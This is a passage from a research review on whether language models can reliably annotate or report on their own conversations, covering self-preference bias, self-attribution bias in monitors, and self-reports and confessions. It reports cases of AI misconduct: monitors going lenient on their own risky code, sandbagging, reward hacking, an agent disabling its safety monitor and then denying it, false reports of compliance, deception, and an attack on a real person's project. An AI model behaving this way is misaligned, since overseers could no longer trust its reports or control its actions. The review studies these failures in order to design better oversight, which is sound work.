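| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher. This would happen if it scored all answers strictly, but its own less strictly. A researcher who looked only at the raw scores could wrongly conclude that such a judge is biased against its own answers.

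When judges saw the authors' names on 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Removing the scoring criteria on 100 questions made little difference (1.26 places). In 200 simulated consultations, judges put their own conversations 0.53 to 0.62 places higher, with no clear trend as the conversations grew from two turns to eight.

The physicians' review was unfinished, so the study measures disagreement with a panel of models, not error against medical experts. The other judges could be wrong, for instance if they overlook a real strength that a model sees in its own answer.

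The results differ from Chae's blind test, plausibly because the medical answers kept their style, formatting and reasoning. Ansari and colleagues suspect that judges respond to such features without needing to identify the author. The test design may also matter, since their judges saw all eight answers side by side, while Chae's judges scored one selection at a time. Removing the model's name before coding transcripts is easy and sensible, but it leaves the style, formatting and reasoning in the text.

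### Family preference

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favour answers from their own model family. They used four families of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges from each family made 9,312 judgments in total, comparing answers from every pair of families in both orders, and no judge rated its own answers.

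The researchers tested whether a family's answers received more support from their own family's judge than from the other judges. Support is the average share of a comparison's single vote that went to the answer. Testing whether a judge gives its own family more support than it gives other families does not separate favouritism from answer quality, and neither does a raw count of self-votes. The two methods give very different results for Qwen, whose answers were the strongest, and Yi, whose answers were the weakest.

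| Answers by | Support from own family's judge | That judge's average support for other families | Average support from the other judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 |

On the obvious test, Qwen's judge had a bias of 0.160 (0.620 − 0.460), and Yi's had almost none (0.497 − 0.501 = −0.004). On the corrected test, both had a bias of 0.076, compared with 0.084 for Gemma and 0.034 for Llama. The bias remained when the researchers controlled for human judgments of quality on a smaller set of answers, although two human annotators had agreed on only about two thirds of the items.

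Familiarity may account for part of this. The judges found text from their own family easier to predict, giving each token (a word or part of a word) about twice the probability on average. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61 percent. That does not prove that familiarity causes the bias, since a shared training history could make text both easier to predict and more appealing.

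Chae and colleagues argue against familiarity as an explanation because judges did not favour their own characteristic selections in the blind test. The test is weak evidence about familiarity in ordinary transcripts, though, since every selection used the same prewritten sentences. This removed most of the differences in wording that make one model's prose more predictable than another's.

### From ranking answers to coding manipulation

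An annotator usually reads one conversation at a time and applies a written definition, so it does not compare its own text directly with another model's. This should reduce self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found much less self-preference when judges answered yes-or-no questions about single answers than when they chose between two answers, but the yes-or-no format did not eliminate it.

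Their measure is easy to apply to annotation. Suppose people find flattery in 100 of model A's replies and 100 of model B's. Model A, as annotator, misses 30 of its own cases and 20 of B's. Its miss rate is 1.5 times as high for its own text as for B's, where a ratio of 1 would mean no self-preference. It would report 70 cases for itself and 80 for B, even though people found 100 in each.

Pombal and colleagues calculated this kind of ratio for 12 judges. On simple instructions that a program could check, such as avoiding commas, most ratios were only slightly above 1 and few clearly differed from 1. On programming tasks, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. The ratio compares rare errors, since 97 percent of GPT-5's verdicts were correct, but it stayed above 7 in three of four groups of tasks sorted by how hard the answers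 were to judge.

The results also depended on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.78 on programming but 0.93 on medical conversations, where GPT-5 had 1.54. The medical comparison is less reliable than the programming one because its reference was a majority vote of five models. A developer can't assume that a model that judged its own writing fairly on one codebook will do so on another.

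The medical questions included negative items, which lower an answer's score if they apply. Self-preference was stronger on these than on positive items, and also strong on questions about communication. Codes for manipulation are nearly all negative items about communication, so these results are concerning. They don't show how large the bias would be for a code such as appeal to guilt.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a direct test. It uses 660 prompts designed to draw out six "dark patterns", including sycophancy, brand bias and attempts to keep users engaged by befriending them. Fourteen models responded to each prompt, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o each coded all 9,240 exchanges. The researchers then checked whether each annotator coded its own model family differently from how the other two coded it.

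The annotators mostly agreed on how the families compared. The researchers describe one exception, brand bias, where the chatbot makes its own company or products look better. Gemini coded less brand bias in its own family's replies than Claude and GPT-4o did. This is consistent with family preference, but with three annotators and six codes, there were 18 chances for such a gap to appear. The published comparison with human coders also combines replies from all 14 models, so it can't show whether Gemini was too lenient or the other two were too strict. The exchanges were single prompts and responses from older models, and they provide little evidence about influence that builds up over a long conversation.

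*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) used longer conversations, although its judges scored the quality of support and did not code manipulation. Five models held ten-turn therapy-style sessions with a simulated patient, then scored every session from 1 to 5 on criteria such as empathy and safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its own sessions 4.84, while the other four judges gave them an average of 4.33. For every other model's sessions, Claude's scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the average of the remaining judges. Three of the other four judges also ranked Claude's sessions first, so quality explains part of its lead, but it does not easily explain why Claude scored only its own sessions above the other judges' average.

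### Same model, sibling, rival or panel

The main reasons to use the author model are that the developer does not have to send private conversations to another company and that the model may be its most capable annotator. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, models that solved more tasks correctly were also better judges, with correlations of about 0.71 to 0.90. However, the author model can overlook some of its own influence on users. It is also a poor choice for comparing a developer's chatbot with its competitors, because any preference for its own writing would favour the developer.

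Using a stronger model from the same family, as Sharma and colleagues did, keeps the data in the same place and may catch problems that the author model missed. But Awuni and colleagues found that judges favoured text from their own family even when a different model had written it, so a model from the same family is not an independent check.

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, suggest reserving one model family for evaluation and keeping it out of the systems under test, but warn that bias may persist because different developers train on overlapping data. A rival developer's model can also be a worse annotator. In DarkBench, agreement with human coders on sycophancy, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.73 for GPT-4o but only 0.27 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Replacing GPT-4o with Gemini to avoid a slight family preference would probably have added more error than it removed.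 A developer concerned about privacy can run a rival's open-weight model on its own servers.

A panel of judges from different model families makes the result less dependent on one model. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote among judges from five families, accuracy stayed the same or improved and self-preference fell, though not to zero. The accuracy of the judges mattered more than the variety of families. Self-preference was higher on items where the judges disagreed, so those are good items to send to people.

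A panel does not have to use more calls than a single judge. Zhu and colleagues rotated five judges so that each scored an equal share of the material. In tests on general conversations with five calls per scenario, a single judge's scores ranked a different model first from the full panel's 51 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the rotation. Rotation evens out the judges' average strictness, but it cannot remove errors that they all share. It also leaves each model judging some of its own text. Excluding models from judging their own transcripts prevents this, but a slightly different panel then scores each model, and a model may look better simply because its strictest judge is missing.

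A sensible compromise for a developer monitoring its own chatbot is to have its most accurate model code all the conversations without author labels, and have an accurate model from another family recode a random sample. People should then code some of the conversations on which the two models disagree and some on which they agree, since both may have missed the same problem. Repeating the procedure on other models' conversations would help show whether the errors are self-serving.

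## How presenting text as the model's own changes its ratings

A text's position in a conversation can also indicate to a model who wrote it. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns marked as either the user's or the assistant's, and the assistant is the model itself. A developer who wants the model to judge a chatbot's reply can paste it into a user turn or leave it in an assistant turn. The text is the same either way, but putting it in an assistant turn implies that the model wrote it.

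In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured how presenting text as a model's own changes the model's ratings of it. They say a model has self-attribution bias if it rates an action as more correct or less risky when the format implies that the action is its own.

### One action in three positions

The researchers compared three formats. In the baseline format, a user turn in a new conversation presents the action with a phrase such as "Here is a proposed code patch", and the model rates it. In the same-turn format, the model takes the action and rates it in a single reply. In the previous-turn format, the action appears in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks the model to rate it.

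The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on three kinds of task. For code correctness, the models wrote patches for real software problems that came with tests, so the researchers knew which patches worked. For code risk, the researchers planted fake maintainers' comments in the software calling for insecure code. They kept only the patches in which a model had followed the planted instruction, then asked the model how risky the patch was or whether to approve it. For computer use, the models rated actions such as clicking a link in a phishing email or forwarding confidential documents to an outsider.

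When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new context, its scores separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Given one working and one failing patch, the model would therefore rank them in the wrong order about 1% of the time in a new context and about 11% of the time in the same-turn format. The AUROC fell because scores rose more for failing patches, which a monitor most needs to catch, than for working ones.

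Self-attribution also changed approval decisions. In one setting, it made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted instruction. In the email scenarios, Claude Opus 4 rated some disclosures of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new context, but 0 when the format presented them as its own. Such reversals were rare, but they were five to ten times as common as reversals in the opposite direction. An earlier version of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, found that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20 percent less risky after the researchers forced them to click it.

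Letting Claude Sonnet 4 do more hidden reasoning before it rated risky code did not consistently reduce the bias.

Not every task shows the effect. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) had four mid-tier models write drafts that broke a checkable rule, such as an instruction to write in capital letters. A program then confirmed that a proposed edit would fix the problem. The models rejected 15.3 percent of these edits to their own drafts when asked in the original conversation. Other models rejected 20.4 percent when shown the same drafts in a new context. With only 85 drafts, the difference could be due to chance. It could also reflect how strict the models are rather than who wrote the draft, because the model in the new context always came from a different family. Still, the results give no sign that the models favored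 their own drafts. Deciding whether to accept a specific correction may leave less room for leniency than giving an overall score.

### Why tests on supplied text miss the bias

Developers normally test a monitor on a fixed set of examples before relying on it. These examples usually come from people or other models, which makes the test off-policy. In an on-policy test, the model judges output it has just produced. The AUROC for code correctness differed greatly between off-policy and on-policy tests.

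| Format | On-policy: model rates its own patches | Off-policy: model rates supplied patches |
|---|---|---|
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |

A developer who ran only the off-policy test would conclude that asking the model about its own work is as good as using a new context.

The columns also differ in which model judged the patches. According to the caption of the plot behind these figures, GPT-5 wrote all the patches and rated them in the on-policy test, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated them in the off-policy test, so some of the gap could come from the change of judge. A grid in which the models rated one another's patches as well as their own provides better evidence. The difference between the baseline and previous-turn formats was largest when a model rated its own patches.

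Off-policy tests sometimes detect the bias, and ratings also shifted in the 200 computer-use scenarios with supplied actions. But supplied text can also produce the opposite result. When the researchers presented identical responses to ethical dilemmas either neutrally or as the model's own, seven of the ten models were on average more critical of the responses presented as their own. The shifts ranged from 2.42 points harsher for Gemma 3 27B to 0.74 points more lenient for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Such a result shows only how a model treats text it did not write, though a developer could mistake it for proof that the model is hard on itself.

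The mistake carries over to any cut-off chosen on supplied text. Suppose a developer wants to catch 90 percent of manipulative replies and finds that 90 out of 100 supplied examples score at least 6 out of 10. It sets the cut-off at 6, then asks the chatbot to rate its own replies in a follow-up question. If this format lowers scores by two points, every reply that would have scored 6 or 7 now falls below the cut-off. If 30 of the 90 examples scored 6 or 7, the monitor catches 60 percent of manipulative replies while the developer believes it catches 90 percent.

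The difference may be partly because models can sometimes tell that text in their own turns came from elsewhere. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into models' turns and asked the models whether they had written it. When the text contradicted Claude Opus 4.5's stable preferences on trivial matters, such as indie games or blockbusters, the model denied writing it in 9 to 35 percent of cases. It never denied writing unaltered text. It disowned 88 percent of transcripts in which the assistant had behaved egregiously badly, but the study had no comparison transcripts in which the bad behaviour was the model's own. On ordinary chat logs, it did little better than chance.

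These results make supplied transcripts hard to interpret as a test of self-annotation. If a developer inserts another chatbot's blatant manipulation into its own model's turns, the model may treat the passage as someone else's and rate it harshly. It might accept subtler flattery as its own. Wang and colleagues also found that some models, notably GPT-5.2 and Gemini, were more likely to claim coding work as their own when it had succeeded.

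### Commitment and recognition

Khullar and colleagues leave the cause of the bias open, but it may be commitment to an earlier answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, gave it advice attributed to another model, and let it answer again. It changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when its original choice was hidden, but only 13.1 percent when the choice was visible. When the choice was visible and the advice was blank, it never changed its answer. When a chatbot is asked a follow-up question about manipulation, its earlier replies are visible to it in the same way.

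The bias is weaker for supplied text, even though that text also appears in the assistant's turn. Commitment alone does not easily explain this difference. Models may be responding to signs that the text is theirs. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, a model's uncertainty about the next token. Llama 3.1 70B was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading those of four other models. Placing an answer in the assistant's turn reduced its uncertainty further. The version of Llama without chat training did not treat its own text differently.

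This matches the ratings, where the bias was strongest when a model's own words appeared in its own turn. But nobody has shown that low uncertainty causes leniency. Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that models use a different internal mechanism when they explicitly report whether text is theirs. That might help explain why telling a model that it wrote something has less effect than showing it the text in its own turn.

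Llama still recognised its own answers, in this implicit sense, when they appeared in a user's turn. Moving a transcript to a new context therefore removes the assistant's turn but keeps the familiar style, so self-preference may remain. For code, however, the LessWrong post *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves* reports that models in a new context were hardly more lenient towards their own patches than towards other models' patches. In the medical results, judges favoured their own unlabelled prose, which suggests that developers should not count on self-preference being so weak in chat.

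### Does naming the author matter?

Khullar and colleagues also kept insecure patches in the user's turn and told the model that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or did not mention authorship. Each model's average scores in these three cases were typically within 0.5 points of each other on a ten-point scale, while the previous-turn format lowered its risk ratings much further. They conclude that explicit labels do not reliably cause the bias. Chae and colleagues, by contrast, found that labels alone moved scores by a clearly significant 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7.

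The two findings are close as a share of the rating scale. Half a point out of 10 is 5 percent, and 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7, which spans six points, is about 7 percent. Chae's label effect on the overall scores of research proposals was only about 2 percent of the scale. Khullar and colleagues call the effect of labels weak because they compare it with the effect of the conversation's format, while Chae and colleagues compare it with zero.

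The tasks could explain any difference that remains. Whether a patch contains a security hole has a correct answer, but whether 20 elements would make a story worth telling does not, so a label has more room to sway the story score. Influence codes fall in between. Whether a chatbot claimed to be conscious is usually plain from the text, but whether its praise was excessive is a matter of judgment.

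Chae's figures also show that labelling a text as someone else's can change its scores more than labelling it as the model's own. Averaged over the ten judges, the label "your own selection" raised scores by about 0.15 points from the unlabelled ratings, and "another language model" lowered them by about 0.28. A company could therefore make its own chatbot look better by telling its annotator only which transcripts came from competitors.

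### From code to long emotional chats

Khullar and colleagues studied code and tool use, with some simpler tests on questions and stories, but not persuasion or conversations with many turns. The story test is the closest to chat. Models wrote short stories in response to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, then rated how harmful the stories were. Ratings tended to shift more when a model rated its own story than when it rated another model's. Presenting text as the model's own would probably also affect how it labels its own flattery or manipulation, since neither commitment nor recognition depends on the text being code.

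The size of the effect is much harder to predict. A failing patch has a definite fault, and a model that overlooks it in one format can find it in another. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found the same for other kinds of errors. On average, models failed to correct 64.5 percent of errors in their own output that they could correct when the errors came from outside. With flattery there may be no definite fault to find, and if a blind spot led the model to overpraise a business plan, that blind spot would remain in a new context.

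It is also uncertain whether the most manipulative messages would gain the most from being presented as the model's own, as the worst code did. If so, a chatbot's ratings would be least reliable for its most serious manipulation. But models are trained to avoid obvious harm, and they may criticize their own blatant threats more readily than their own warm but misguided compliments.

In a long chat, the earlier messages can also influence the model, a problem that the single patches did not have. *DelusionEval* (Moore, 2026) gave models real conversation histories from people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0 percent of the time, and this rose to 41.1 percent when the history included another 350 messages. These models were replying to users rather than annotating the chats, but a model asked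 to annotate at the end of a chat would be under the same influence.

Some evidence suggests that a direct question avoids this problem. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) found that models asked explicitly about a user's distress recognised it almost equally well with and without a delusional storyline, even though some smaller open models intervened less when the storyline was present. A coding question might work the same way, but recognising a user's distress does not require a model to find fault with its own replies.

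The bias could reverse if the person asking is upset. Kumaran and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, so a chatbot accused of manipulation might admit to something it had not done. The patch experiments used neutral requests for a rating, so they do not show which tendency would be stronger with an upset user.

### Rules for presenting transcripts

The safest procedure is to copy the transcript into a user turn of a new conversation and present it as a document to annotate. Instructing the model to "judge the conversation above impartially" is not a substitute, because the earlier messages remain in its context. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026), which studies how models recover from users' pressure to accept a wrong answer, distinguishes telling a model to ignore earlier messages from deleting or rebuilding the history.

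Khullar and colleagues warn that asking a follow-up question instead is probably less accurate, though developers may be tempted to do so because it is simple and lets the system reuse the processing it has already done on the conversation.

A new context alone does not make a model a good annotator. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 planted errors in code, documents and scripts. A review in a new session had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 28.6 percent, compared with 21.7 percent for a second review in the original session. However, a single review in the original session scored 27.1 percent, which was not significantly worse than the new session. All the reviews missed most of the errors. Song also excluded one run because he could not verify its records.

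Speaker labels should be neutral. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), a study of spoken conversations between models, gives its judge an anonymised transcript in which "Speaker A" is the model that spoke first. For influence coding, the judge also needs to know which speaker is the chatbot, because "I am conscious" is a different event when a chatbot says it than when a person does. The prompt can state that Speaker A is a person and Speaker B is an AI chatbot, without using "you", "the assistant" or "another model". It should describe every developer's transcripts in the same words.

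A chatbot may reveal that it wrote the text by introducing itself or mentioning its developer. The researcher can replace these names with a placeholder unless a code such as brand bias depends on them. Formatting can also reveal the source. In one of Wang's experiments, the testing software had left hidden tags in GPT-5.2's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign of who had written the messages, and its answers about authorship changed when the researchers removed the tags.

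Each transcript should have its own session, and the annotator should not see codes it has already assigned. Kumaran's results suggest that a model shown its first answer tends to repeat it, which would make the coding look more reliable than it is.

Finally, the developer should test the procedure on real conversations the model had, using the same prompt and format as in the full analysis. Having the model code the same sample both in a new context and through a follow-up question shows how much the format matters, without human labels. If the model labels 9 percent of conversations as flattery in a new context but only 6 percent through a follow-up question, the follow-up format has lowered the estimate by a third. People have to code the same conversations to determine which figure is more accurate.

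## Asking a model directly about its own conduct

A user who suspects that a chatbot has pushed her into a decision will probably ask it, "Did you manipulate me?" A developer can ask a similar question at the end of every session, such as "Did you follow the rules?" The answers are self-reports, which are statements a model makes about its own conduct when asked.

Self-report overlaps with annotation, because the model may answer by rereading the conversation, and models are lenient towards text in their own turns. But an annotator applies a written definition of manipulation, while a user who asks "Did you manipulate me?" lets the chatbot decide what the word means. Self-report is attractive mainly because the user can also ask about the chatbot's intent, which a chat log doesn't record. For example, the user can ask why it recommended one lender over another.

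### Where the answer could come from

A self-report adds to annotation only if the model has information that an outside reader lacks. One possible source is the reasoning that many models write before they reply, which users often cannot see. The model can report a line such as "she is wavering, so stress the deadline" if the product has kept the reasoning in the model's context instead of deleting it after each reply.

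In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) describe a second source of information for a model's reports. As a model writes, it computes internal values called activations, which it can use again later in the session, so it might draw on information it never put into words. The researchers do not yet know how much this helps. They suggest testing whether a model reports more accurately on its own transcripts than on another model's. To test reports about influence, a developer could also give a second model the same transcript and question. If the second model does just as well, the first probably relied only on the transcript.

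Several things can distort a model's answer about its own conduct. Chatbots tend to agree with users, so they may admit to something when accused of it, or deny it when the user seems to hope they will. A companion chatbot may stay in character and declare its love when a user asks whether it has been trying to keep him online. Training can also reward reassuring answers whether or not they are true, because graders often can't check what a model says about itself.

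### How the tone of a question can change the answer

In an invented example, a potter asks a chatbot whether to rent a shop that has stood empty for seven months. The chatbot sets out the costs fairly, then adds, "Places like this get snapped up within days, so I'd sign this week." She signs, and the next day she asks, "You weren't pushing me yesterday, were you?" The chatbot replies that it only explained the costs and that the decision was hers.

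Suppose she instead writes, "You manipulated me. You knew I was insecure about my work, and you used it." The chatbot apologises and agrees that it exploited her insecurity.

Both answers are wrong. The first leaves out a clear case of false urgency in the conversation. The second includes a claim about her insecurity that the chatbot took from her accusation, though the conversation contains nothing about it. She would learn more by asking the chatbot to quote any sentence that pressed her to decide quickly and to give its evidence for that sentence. She could then check the quotation herself.

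The false admission is realistic. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports that confession rates among 14 models with implanted quirks varied greatly with the wording of the question. A control model with no implanted quirk also gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession, in which its goals were mainly to maximise engagement and collect data. The details depended largely on the question. A user who asks a chatbot whether it is trying to keep her hooked could get a similarly invented confession.

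### OpenAI's confessions

In December 2025, OpenAI introduced a method to try to make self-reports more honest by rewarding them separately from the task. The model first does its task and receives the usual reward. It is then asked for a "confession", a report in which it lists what a good answer should have done, says whether its answer did it, and notes any doubts or judgement calls. A judge model grades this report for honesty alone. If the model cheated on the task and admits it, it keeps the task reward and also receives the confession reward.

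Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the second reward. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming problem and a 50 percent chance of tricking the grader. Cheating then pays better than trying. In the confession, the model can deny cheating or explain how it cheated. Honesty pays better if

$$P(\text{judge accepts a true confession}) > P(\text{judge accepts a false denial})$$

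Even if the judge accepts half of all false denials, a model that has cheated does better to confess as long as the judge accepts true confessions more than half the time. The researchers expect the judge to do so, because the model can easily show how it cheated, and the judge has to check only that one claim.

One experiment tested this with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write sentences with an exact number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number, such as "(12)", after sentences of a different length, and the judge got worse at spotting failures during training. The same judge graded the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent.

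The researchers also compared the model's confessions before and after training. They used tests that were unlike the training tasks, and each test defined its own kind of bad behaviour. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference. When it had behaved badly, training made it more likely to say it had failed an objective because of the behaviour, and less likely to say it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred.

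Results on one test seemed to get worse with training. The test measured sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in a model that had been told its developer would not deploy it if it scored above 50 percent. In most of the apparent misses, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it had done so to stay below the limit. Such a confession would be of limited use for coding manipulation, because manipulation differs from a mistake in the reason behind it. A chatbot might admit that it told the potter to sign quickly but leave out why.

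Confessions were also more likely to fail when the model was confused than when it had misbehaved on purpose. This seriously limits their use for detecting sycophancy, because a chatbot that praises a perpetual-motion machine without recognizing that it is impossible has no basis for confessing to excessive praise. The judge may miss the problem too. It can check a confession about word counts by counting, but to check one about excessive praise it has to assess how much praise the idea deserved. If it makes the same mistake as the chatbot, it will reward the chatbot's denial.

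Barak and colleagues add that a model might answer every question on the form honestly and still not reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about. In many of their tests, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the model's reasoning, although some of those tests measured whether a hint had affected an answer and did not involve wrongdoing.

A model trained to admit factual mistakes may also admit to other conduct. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked, then gave it tasks with a hidden objective that it was supposed to conceal. When questioned, it tended to reveal the objective, although the earlier training had not involved hidden objectives. This result may not extend to manipulation, because the model could read the instructed objective in its context, whereas a tendency to flatter isn't written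 there.

### Self-reports about invented user profiles

In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured how often chatbots that remember their users make things up about them, and how much of this the models report. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, for instance that someone was a software engineer who went rock climbing and owned a cat. The models then did six tasks for each person, such as writing a dating profile or describing the person's apartment.

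In a separate turn, each model listed the claims it had made about the person and sorted them into four classes. "Grounded" claims repeated the facts, and "reasonable" claims went one common-sense step further. "Stereotype" claims relied on a group the person belonged to, and "fabricated" claims had no basis. Stereotype and fabricated claims both count as over-inference. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the 12 models, independently sorted the models' 143,616 claims. On a sample of 400, it agreed with a human annotator 95 percent of the time about whether a claim was over-inference.

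The table shows the share of claims that each of six models, and the judge, classed as over-inference.

| Model | Model's own report | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

A company that chose the model with the lowest self-reported rate of over-inference would choose Qwen3 8B, which had the highest rate according to the judge. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.60, so models that reported less over-inference tended to commit more. With so few models, this estimate is uncertain (95 percent interval −0.90 to 0.06), and without the two models at the top of the table, the correlation is only about −0.33. The judge might have been lenient towards Claude Opus 4.6, which comes from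 the same developer, but that would not explain the 36-point gap for Qwen3 8B.

Sun and colleagues suggest that models differ in how strictly they label their own claims. Kimi K2.5 readily labelled its inferences unfounded, while Qwen3 8B labelled nearly everything reasonable. If so, the self-reported rate mostly measures how strictly a model labels.

Self-reports were more useful for comparing responses from the same model. For each model, the researchers tested how well its self-reported rate identified the responses that the judge placed above that model's median for over-inference. The AUROC ranged from 0.58 for Qwen3 8B to 0.83 for Qwen3.6 Plus, and was above 0.75 for nine of the 12 models. A developer could therefore use self-reports to decide which of its chatbot's conversations people should read first, even if the self-reported total is far too low.

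The models were much more careful when the researchers asked them to list what they could infer from the three facts and give their evidence. The judge rejected only 0.7 to 4.6 percent of these inferences. A model can therefore be cautious when asked what it knows about a user and still invent details about him, such as an apartment, in the next task.

### Recognising and predicting deception

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could predict its own deception in *Confidently Deceptive*. They showed Qwen3 32B two of its own responses to the same scenario, one deceptive and one not, and told it to pick the one it would be more likely to give, not the more ethical one. They then fine-tuned the model on nearly 22,000 misaligned answers to ethical dilemmas and repeated the test.

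| Scenarios | Predicted the deceptive response before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ThoughtCrime (two-option ethical decisions) | 8.8% | 48.2% |
| DeceptionBench (conflicting motives and outside pressure) | 31.0% | 73.5% |

The predictions moved in the direction of the training, although the training examples did not describe the model itself. This suggests that a model's self-predictions can reflect a change in its tendencies. But the model had to choose between two responses, so 73.5 percent is not an estimate of how often it deceives people.

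In another test, the researchers gave the model a single response, the reasoning behind it and a definition of deception, and asked whether the response was deceptive. The model recognised 88 to 95 percent of deceptive responses before fine-tuning and 95 to 99 percent afterwards. So it could still identify deception even as it more often predicted that it would choose to deceive. These figures cover only deceptive responses, so a model that called every response deceptive would score 100 percent.

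An indirect question may reveal deception without mentioning it. Asad and colleagues asked models how likely their answers were to be factually correct. In scenarios that did not tell the models to lie, low ratings separated deceptive from other responses with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.86 on two benchmarks for Qwen3 32B, and 0.72 and 0.83 for GLM-4.7 Flash. Asking Qwen how firmly it could defend its answer worked less well (0.73 and 0.72). Another model, which had agreed well with human annotators, provided the reference labels. In the invented example, the potter could ask how likely it is that a shop in her area finds a tenant within days, which gives the chatbot less reason to defend itself or apologise.

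This approach fails when a model rates its own falsehoods as true. The researchers also tested models trained to answer factual questions wrongly whenever a message contained a trigger, such as a female name. One version of Qwen2.5 72B gave its false answers an average 87 percent chance of being correct, and its ratings distinguished true answers from false ones no better than chance. False flattery that a model rates as true would be just as hard to detect this way.

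### Gaps between statements and conduct

In July 2026, during a security test run by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project whose owner had nothing to do with the test. The model had described the real people involved as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the situation for the institute with simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its work so far, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the attack.

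After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking was out of scope and would harm a real person. When the researchers let it continue, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. Of the seven models they compared, six frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This gap between answers and behavior depended partly on the wording of the question. Only three models showed it clearly when asked only whether the person was real.

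The question may explain part of the gap, because it directs the model's attention to harm. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm. A chatbot might similarly say that it is wrong to rush a customer with a false deadline and then use one to close a sale, so its stated principles are poor evidence of its conduct. But the result gives some hope for annotation, because a model asked about a specific act may recognise a problem that it ignored while acting.

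The answers also became less accurate as the work went on. The longer Mythos 5 worked, the more often it answered that its target was simulated. Across all the models, every justification the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported this conclusion, which made the attack seem acceptable. A developer who asks only at the end of a long task may get the answer that best fits what the model has already done.

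ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an OpenAI case from October 2026 in which an agent moving a program to a new system removed its connection to a safety monitor, to match a reference version. The agent then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitor. OpenAI called the behaviour possibly "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI could check the denial against what had happened to the software. But when a chatbot denies having flattered someone, the only record is the conversation, and people may disagree about what it shows.

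One false denial doesn't show how common such denials are, but two studies of agents' final reports give some idea. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which covers rule violations in realistic work tasks, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance after 12 of 20 violations, and Muse Glimmer 30B after 12 of 19. Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never did, though they had only 10 and 5 violations in the sample. Other reports were true but easy to misread. After 9 of its 20 violations, gpt-oss-120b described what it had done without calling it a violation. A chatbot's "I encouraged her to act while the shop was available" would be easy to misread in the same way, so it is better to ask the model for the facts and have someone else apply the code.

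*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 44 model versions on tasks where the instructions conflicted with the tests. By its corrected estimates, agents mentioned the conflict in about 83 percent of their final reports when they had not cheated and about 51 percent when they had. Versions that cheated more also disclosed less, with a rank correlation of −0.74. *Unfinished-Bench* shows a similar pattern. Self-reports are therefore least dependable for the models that most need checking.

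### What an admission or a denial is worth

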